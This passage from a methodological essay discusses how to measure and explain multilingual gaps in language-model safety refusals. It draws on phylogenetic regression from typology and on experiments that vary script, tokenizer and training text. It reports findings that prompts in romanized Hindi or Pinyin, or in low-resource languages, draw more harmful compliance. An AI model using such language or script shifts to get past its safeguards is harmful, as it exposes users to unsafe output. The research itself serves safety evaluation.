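Here d is the distance between two languages, s sets the strength of the effect, and r sets its range. The model estimates s and r from the data. With a range of 1,000 km, the correlation would be 0.64 between Korean and Chinese (Seoul to Beijing), 0.52 between Korean and Japanese, and 0.11 between Chinese and Japanese. This avoids choosing a cutoff distance, but each language still needs a single location.

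They tested whether, among 780 languages, those that put the verb before the object use more prefixes. The effect was large without controls and still clear with random effects for family and continent-sized area. With the phylogenetic tree and the spatial Gaussian process, the estimate was so uncertain that they concluded there was probably no effect, though the wide intervals also allow for a modest one.

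The model comparison is more informative. Removing the Gaussian process worsened the predictive score by 15.9, and replacing the tree with family labels worsened it by 16.1. Making both changes and adding random effects for six large areas worsened it by 55.7. The area effects made almost no difference, so a label like "Asia" is a poor control for language contact.

In *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025) applied similar controls to 191 proposed universals, with about 1,650 languages per test on average. They repeated each analysis with 100 different trees so that the result wouldn't depend on one doubtful reconstruction.

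The data supported 174 of the universals without controls, but only 89 with controls for ancestry and location. When family labels replaced the tree, 67 of those 89 were still supported. The labels may not account for the whole drop, because the analysis that used them also excluded small families and let the effects differ between families.

The two research groups disagree about Greenberg's claim on affixes. Verkerk and colleagues list it among the broad universals that are poorly supported, while Jäger finds strong support. Jäger coded it differently, using a five-step scale from suffixing to prefixing, and didn't control for location. A correlation that "survives correction" in one study may therefore not survive a different correction or coding.

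### What could stand in for a tree of refusals

No published study seems to have applied phylogenetic or spatial regression to the safety scores of language models. The closest work is by Wang and colleagues, who studied concepts in 81 languages. They used genealogical and geographic distance as predictors, not to model correlated errors. They describe their word-list measure as only an approximation of relatedness.

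A model's refusals didn't evolve on a tree, which isn't necessarily fatal. Jäger says that even in his own studies the tree doesn't have to be a faithful history, because it serves as a proxy for how similar languages should be. The question for refusals is whether similarity in basic vocabulary is a good proxy for similarity in a model's errors. There are several alternatives:

| Source of the matrix | What it captures | Main weakness |
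|---|---|---|
| Word-list tree | Inherited vocabulary | Ignores script and most borrowing |
| Map distance | Contact between neighbors | Ignores script and contact through the web |
| Token overlap | Script, spelling and loanwords | Misses similar words in different scripts |
| Model representations | Similarity as the model encodes it | May already reflect resource level |

A word-list tree is based on how words sound, so it places Hindi and Urdu almost together even though a model receives them in different scripts. A distance based on token overlap would separate them. You could calculate it from translations of the same text by comparing how often each token occurs in each language. The result would be specific to a tokenizer, which is an advantage because Qwen and Llama may split the same language differently.

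Model representations, like those that Rama and colleagues extracted from multilingual BERT, are closer to what determines an answer. But if a model represents every low-resource language poorly, they may look alike for that reason. A regression that uses a similarity matrix built from these representations would then attribute part of the effect of scarce text to similarity between languages. Using representations from before safety training wouldn't solve this, because text is already scarce in pre-training.

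The correlations in a hand-built matrix must also be mathematically compatible with one another. If Hindi and Persian each have a correlation of 0.8 with Urdu, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.28. Entering 0 because Hindi and Persian use different scripts creates a matrix that implies negative variances, and software may reject it or return meaningless results.

Researchers can compare candidate matrices by how well they predict the refusal rate of a language left out of the data. They should also test predictions for languages with no close relative in the data, since most untested languages are in that position. The *SIGTYP 2020 Shared Task* (2020), a competition to predict features of languages, did this by removing from the training data every language in the same genus as a test language or within 1,000 km of one. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* left out only one language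 at a time, so its predictions for one Germanic language could draw on four others.

### A trial on the 23 languages

In a rough trial on the refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues published for Qwen2.5-7B, correcting for relatedness between languages hardly changed the estimated gap between the high and low resource tiers. The trial used the error correlations from the imaginary tree above, which are 0.8 between languages of the same genus, such as German and Dutch, 0.3 between other members of the same family, and 0 between families. With resource tier as the predictor, generalized least squares gives a gap of 57.6 points. Ordinary regression gives 56.8, and a uniform correlation of 0.5 within families gives 56.9.

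The tree also fits badly. The observed rates are about 4,000 times as probable under independent errors as under this tree. Much of the misfit comes from related languages whose rates lie on opposite sides of their tier averages, such as Hindi and Sinhala, or Arabic and Amharic. Dividing each residual by its tier's standard deviation, which allows for the greater spread in the low tier, reduces the factor to about 400, still in favor of independence.

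Close relatives in the high tier don't cluster either. Qwen's average refusal rate is 87.3% in the three Germanic languages, 86.0% in the three Romance ones and 87.0% in the two Slavic ones, while English and Dutch, both Germanic, differ by 4.2 points. This evidence is weaker because sampling error could explain most of the differences between rates this similar.

So after accounting for tier, a strong tree effect is unlikely for this model, though a weak one is still possible and other models could differ.

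### Estimating λ from a few languages

An analyst would normally estimate λ, the strength of the tree, from the data rather than assume it. With few species, that estimate can be far off. In *Is your phylogeny informative?*, Boettiger, Coop and Ralph (2011) simulated 1,000 datasets on a tree of 13 finch species with a true λ of 0.6. The most common estimate was 0, and the next most common was 1, so a researcher would usually have concluded either that ancestry didn't matter or that it explained everything. With 281 species, the 95% interval was 0.45 to 0.69.

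*Community Phylogenetics* cites a more encouraging result by Freckleton and colleagues, who detected a phylogenetic signal in over 90% of simulations with 20 species. But detecting a signal, particularly a strong one, is easier than measuring its strength.

A multilingual safety test provides less information than its number of languages suggests. Of the 253 pairs among the 23 languages, only 71 are within a family, and 66 of those are Indo-European. An estimate of λ would therefore mostly describe Indo-European. The 38-language sycophancy study has more related pairs, but over half of its languages are Indo-European too. Guzmán Naranjo and Becker found their estimates unstable even with random samples of 100 languages, though their model also had to estimate the effect of geography.

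Boettiger and colleagues recommend simulating new data from the fitted model many times and re-estimating λ each time to see how much it varies. With 10 to 40 languages, the estimates will often span almost the whole range of possible values. In that case, it is better to report the effect of resource level at several fixed values of λ, such as 0, 0.5 and 1, and with more than one matrix. In biology, *Ecological Predictors of Organelle Genome Evolution* similarly fitted the same regression under several assumptions about how traits evolve.

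### The costs of correcting too much

Even though estimates of λ are so poor, applying the tree at full strength isn't cautious if the correction is unnecessary. The table shows the true standard error of the slope in the Spanish, Portuguese and Greek example, assuming a single language's error has a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Method | Errors are independent | Errors follow the tree |
|---|---|---|
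| Ordinary regression | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Tree at full strength | 9.0 | 4.9 |

When the errors are independent, the tree makes the estimate less precise because it puts most of the weight on the comparison between Spanish and Portuguese. The formula would also give a standard error of 4.9 instead of 9.0, although estimating the standard deviation from the data would reduce this gap on average.

Correcting for relatedness can also remove the effect a researcher wants to measure. Suppose safety training in English carries over to German and Dutch because they are related to English. In a study testing for this, relatedness is the cause of interest, and a tree in the error term may absorb much of its effect. It is better to make relatedness to English a predictor and use the covariance matrix only for the remaining variation.

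Including a phylogenetic tree in the regression also widens the interval for the effect of grammar, since typological distance varies mostly between branches. The wider interval is correct if whole branches share errors, but otherwise the researcher has discarded good evidence. In a small study, the researcher usually can't tell which is true.

Trees can also correct too little. Macklin-Cordes and Round point out that the known extent of a language family depends partly on how thoroughly linguists have studied it, and that some relationships are too old to detect. When a tree omits a distant relationship, it gives the related languages a covariance of 0. Jäger's tree connects different families, but he adds family effects because he thinks those links may be unreliable.

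Missing ancient links between languages are probably a minor problem for a study of refusals. If two languages separated so long ago that linguists can't find the connection in their vocabulary, a language model is unlikely to benefit from it. Assuming zero correlation is a bigger problem for languages that are alike today for other reasons. For example, a standard family tree treats Japanese and Korean as independent, but Llama-3.1-8B's low refusal rates in both may have a common cause.

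## Experiments that change one factor at a time

A regression can't separate two causes that always vary together. If every language with little text also had a rare script, and every language with plenty of text had a common one, a gap in refusal between the two groups could be due to the amount of text, the script or both. Testing more models wouldn't help, because there would still be no language with little text and a common script, or with plenty of text and a rare one.

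A researcher can try to change a single factor, for example by writing Khmer in Latin letters or by training a model on only a little German. Because the researcher decides what changes, a developer's special interest in one language can't explain the result. But changing one factor usually changes something else, as a dispute about grammar shows.

### Are some languages harder to model?

In an agglutinative language such as Turkish, a word can have many parts, each with one meaning. "Evleri" ("the houses", as an object) is "ev" (house) plus a plural suffix and an object suffix. In a fusional language such as Spanish, one ending often combines several meanings. The "-ó" in "habló" ("she spoke") marks tense, person and number.

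Language models tend to do worse in agglutinative languages, and Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, asked why. Part of their evidence for the gap comes from 1,989 models that Chang and colleagues had trained, each on one of 252 languages. These tiny models have 5 to 30 million parameters and were trained on matched amounts of text, from 1 million to 1 billion tokens.

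Arnett and Bergen compared the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely ones. Word structure predicted perplexity even after they controlled for model size, number of tokens and language family (p = 0.02). So the gap remained when every language had the same number of tokens.

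They then tested three explanations. The first was that tokenizers cut agglutinative words in the wrong places. But across 22 languages, tokenizers split words at the tested boundary more often in agglutinative languages (66%) than in fusional ones (53%). The second was that tokenizers are less efficient in agglutinative languages. The same text did take 3.5% more tokens in those languages, but token counts didn't correlate with perplexity.

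The third was that agglutinative languages had received less content. Arnett and Bergen tested this on Goldfish, another set of single-language models. Its makers had scaled each language's training text by its byte premium, the number of bytes a text takes in that language divided by the number it takes in English. A language with a byte premium of 3 gets 30 megabytes for every 10 of English. In these models, average perplexity was 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.077). Arnett and Bergen concluded that the amount of data explains the gap and that no language is harder to model because of its word structure.

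That is a strong conclusion to draw from a p-value of 0.077. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 23 points, so a substantial gap could remain. The reported t-statistic of 1.18 would give a p-value of about 0.24, so there is also a misprint somewhere.

### Equal tokens and equal content

The idea behind the third explanation is sound. If a book takes 100,000 tokens in English and 150,000 in Turkish, a million tokens will cover ten books in English but fewer than seven in Turkish. Shani and colleagues make the same point about budgets measured in bytes, which cover less content in scripts that use two or three bytes per character.

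How much the content differs between languages depends on the tokenizer, and in the 1,989 models each language had its own. If agglutinative languages needed only 3.5% more tokens for the same text, they got about 3% less content on average, which is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Something else may have changed between the two sets of models.

### The reply

Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, found that the Goldfish tokenizers had a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens instead of 32,000 and were trained on much more text. The models and languages also differed. Only three languages appear in all three of Arnett and Bergen's tests, so nobody can tell whether scaling the text made the gap fade.

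They also object to the other two tests. The first checked only the boundary between a word's stem and its suffix, although agglutinative words often have several suffixes. It would also give a perfect score to a tokenizer that cuts "gathered" into single letters. When Poelman and colleagues checked every boundary in 13 languages, neither group did consistently better. In the second test, the analysis code counted every measurement three times. Without the duplicates, the 3.5% difference in token counts would not be statistically significant (p is about 0.16).

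Another objection is that two gaps can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold without good evidence that they differ. Suppose the perplexity gap is 20 points before scaling and 14 after, each with a standard error of 8. The first gap is significant (p is about 0.01) and the second isn't (p is about 0.08). But the change is only 6 points, with a standard error of √(8² + 8²), or 11.3, so these results are no evidence that scaling changed the gap.

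For a sound test, Poelman and colleagues would train two models per language with the same tokenizer, architecture and test text. One would get 10 megabytes of training text, and the other would get 10 megabytes multiplied by the language's byte premium. The analyst would test whether the gap between the groups shrinks.

This also requires a fair way to compare scores across languages, and perplexity isn't one. Two correct English translations of a Spanish sentence can have different perplexities, so the choice of translation could decide which language looks harder. Poelman and colleagues also propose replacing the two groups of languages with a scale based on how many different tokens can follow a given token within a word. English scores 2.1 on this scale, German 4.0 and Finnish 7.1. They haven't yet shown that the scale predicts how well models do.

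Even their paired test would not settle whether word structure makes a language harder to model. Long words are one reason a language needs more bytes, so scaling by bytes may remove part of grammar's own effect. Shani and colleagues conclude from a wide survey that such gaps often shrink after normalization, but their evidence includes Arnett and Bergen's paper, so it is not fully independent.

### Designs for refusal

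The same approach can test the proposed causes of unsafe behavior.

| What the researcher changes | What stays the same | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the safety data | Pre-training text, tokenizer | Quality of the examples, language of the answers |
| Script of the prompts | Language, grammar, content | Fertility, familiarity of the written form |
| Tokenizer | Architecture, training corpus | Content covered by a fixed number of tokens |
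| Amount of text in one language | Tokenizer, grammar, script | Share of other languages, or total training |

### Safety data in one language

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tried the first design in 12 European languages. They took versions of Llama 3.1 whose tendency to refuse had been deliberately removed and trained them to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, using 2,889 examples per language. The table shows the share of harmful requests that still got a harmful answer. The lower-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

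| Safety data | 8B, higher-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, higher-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| All 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |

English data alone prevented most harmful answers in every language. In the lower-resource languages, however, it worked better than data in all 12 languages for the 8B model and far worse for the 70B model. With English data alone, the 70B model still gave harmful answers to 20% of requests in Slovenian. Testing only the 8B model would therefore have led a researcher to give the wrong advice for the 70B model.

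English-only training also used a twelfth as many examples as training in all 12 languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues avoided this problem in another set of runs by training the 8B model on one language at a time. On average, the model then gave harmful answers to 3% of requests in the training language and 10% in the other eleven. The rate in the other languages ranged from 3% after training in English to 22% after training in Latvian.

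They report that safety carries over better between related languages. Subtracting the average effect of each training language and each test language from their results gives a rough check of this. Harmful answers are then about 2 points less common when the two languages belong to the same branch, such as Slavic, and Lithuanian and Latvian account for about half of that difference. The choice of training language matters much more, although some of its apparent effect could be luck because there was only one run per language.

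Some of the apparent transfer may have other explanations. After English-only training, the 8B model answered German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian prompts in their own language far less often, so it may have been switching languages to refuse. The original Llama models had also learned to refuse before someone removed the behavior, and the new training may have revived it. All 12 languages are Indo-European and use the Latin alphabet, so the results provide little evidence about Khmer or Amharic.

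Transfer was weaker in other experiments. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that safety data from high-resource languages didn't reliably protect other languages unless training also included some data in those languages. In *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), models trained only on high-resource safety data still gave harmful answers to between 7% and 43% of requests, depending on the model and the test.

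### One language in two scripts

Serbian is close to ideal for the second design, because it is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and either script can be converted to the other letter by letter. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) gave Gemma 3 models the same 30 sentences in both scripts and compared which internal features became active. The two versions of each sentence had no tokens in common, but their active features overlapped by 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. The overlap between scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

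Hindi gave a different result in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026). In models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, Hindi in Devanagari and Hindi in Latin letters mostly activated different units. The two studies used different measures, and models probably see much more Serbian in both scripts than Hindi in Latin letters. Neither study measured refusal.

Nawal and colleagues measured how often four commercial models agreed to fetch a web page for a harmful request. The rate was 39% in English. For Hindi, it was 43% in Devanagari and 70% in Latin letters. For Chinese, it was 44% in characters and 74% in Pinyin, the standard Latin spelling. The effect of using Latin letters ranged from 7 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash to 57 for Chinese in Claude Haiku 4.5.

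So the Latin alphabet doesn't make a language safer by itself. The Hindi result also counts against fertility as the main cause. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) cites a system that cut the number of tokens to between a half and a quarter by writing Indian languages in Latin letters. If high fertility were the main problem, writing Hindi in Latin letters should have improved safety.

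A better explanation is that models have seen little text in the new written form. *BanglaShield* tests this directly by varying the written forms in a small safety classifier's training data. Trained only on Bangla script, the classifier scored 87 out of 100 on prompts in that script and 39 on the same prompts in Latin letters. Trained on both forms and on mixed-language text, it scored 88 on the Bangla-script prompts and 84 on the Latin-letter ones.

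*One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) goes further by training models from the start on the same text in different scripts. Models trained on Latin letters did only 0.5% to 1.3% worse on average than those trained on the usual script, with practically no loss for Arabic, Hindi and Russian. These models analyze text and don't write answers, but the result suggests that script matters much less when training exposure is equal. Changing the script of prompts for an already trained model therefore tests the effect of unfamiliarity as much as the effect of script.

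A change of script can also reduce understanding without making answers more harmful. On average, the six chat models in *BanglaShield* responded appropriately to 78% of the test prompts in Bangla script and 68% in Latin letters, yet the share of harmful requests they helped with hardly changed (36% and 34%). One model, Command A+, helped with fewer harmful requests in Latin letters, but it also became much worse at answering prompts that were merely offensive, so it probably helped less only because it understood less.

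Small models may exaggerate the effect of script, since Karne found more overlap in larger ones. But Nawal and colleagues found that the effect also appears in commercial models. Outside safety, *Script Gap* (2025) found that models scored an average of 5.4 points lower at sorting health messages by urgency when the same messages were written in Latin letters.

### Tokenizers and amounts of text

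*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared 54 tokenizers while keeping the architecture, training corpus and number of training tokens fixed. The choice of tokenizer affected every language, especially those with little training text. But giving those languages a larger share of the tokenizer's own training data made the models worse at predicting them, so developers can't assume that more vocabulary for a neglected language will help it.

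If models are trained on the same number of tokens, a tokenizer that splits text more finely gives its model less content. Training on the same documents instead would require more training steps with some tokenizers than with others. *TokEval* also trains models that differ only in their tokenizers. Both studies concern general language modeling or ability, so they don't show how much a new tokenizer would change refusal.

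Researchers could test how the amount of Swahili text affects refusal by training several copies of a model on different amounts of it, giving them all the same English safety training, and measuring refusal in Swahili. If the total amount of training text is fixed, copies with more Swahili get less of other text. If the total increases with the added Swahili, a copy trained on extra English text instead would show how much of any improvement comes from training longer.

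The copies would have to be fairly large. A model with 30 million parameters can't hold a conversation, so its refusal rate would mean nothing. Even models with several billion parameters can mislead. Nawal and colleagues also measured how often models gave harmful answers after fetching a page:

| Models | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, lower-resource languages | Requests understood, lower-resource languages |
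|---|---|---|---|
| Four with 3 to 14 billion parameters | 64% | 53% | 32% |
| Four commercial models | 47% | 61% | 88% |

In the lower-resource languages (Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole), the small models look safer than in English and the commercial models look less safe. The small models probably look safer in part because they often didn't understand the request. Adding Swahili text to a small model could therefore make it give more harmful answers simply because it would understand more requests. An experiment should measure understanding alongside refusal and use models of several sizes.

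### Comparing finished models

Comparing existing models that developers built for particular languages avoids the expense of training new ones, but these models may differ from others in several ways at once. In the study by Shah and colleagues, Sarvam-M, a model for Indian languages, was no more sycophantic in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Its training data, tokenizer or tuning could explain this result, since all three may differ from those of the other models. Testing 38 languages doesn't separate these explanations, because Sarvam-M has the same training data, tokenizer and tuning in every language tested.

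TigerLLM, a model for Bangla, had the opposite result. It responded appropriately to 72% of the Bangla-script prompts in *BanglaShield*, the lowest rate of the six models, compared with 87% for Claude Haiku 4.5. This doesn't show that specializing in a language makes a model less safe either, because TigerLLM differs from the other models in more than its specialization. It has 9 billion parameters, compared with 31 billion for Gemma 4 and 400 billion for Llama 4 Maverick, and its developers used their own approach to safety training.

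A partial remedy is to compare gaps instead of rates:

effect = (specialized model's rate in Hindi − its rate in English) − (general model's rate in Hindi − its rate in English)

Suppose the specialized model refuses 80% of harmful requests in Hindi and 90% in English, and the general model refuses 60% and 95%. The Hindi-minus-English gaps are −10 and −35 points, so the effect is 25 points. Subtracting the gaps cancels anything that raises or lowers refusal equally in both languages, such as a more cautious developer, but it doesn't show whether the 25 points come from data, tokenizer or tuning.

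Models that share more of their design, such as Baichuan2 and LLaMA-2 in the brain-imaging study by Guo and colleagues, make better comparisons. A developer could improve on this by starting from an existing model and releasing one copy after adding Hindi text and another after then adding Hindi safety data. Adding Hindi text could weaken the refusals that the original model had already learned, so researchers would also need a copy trained on the same amount of extra English text.
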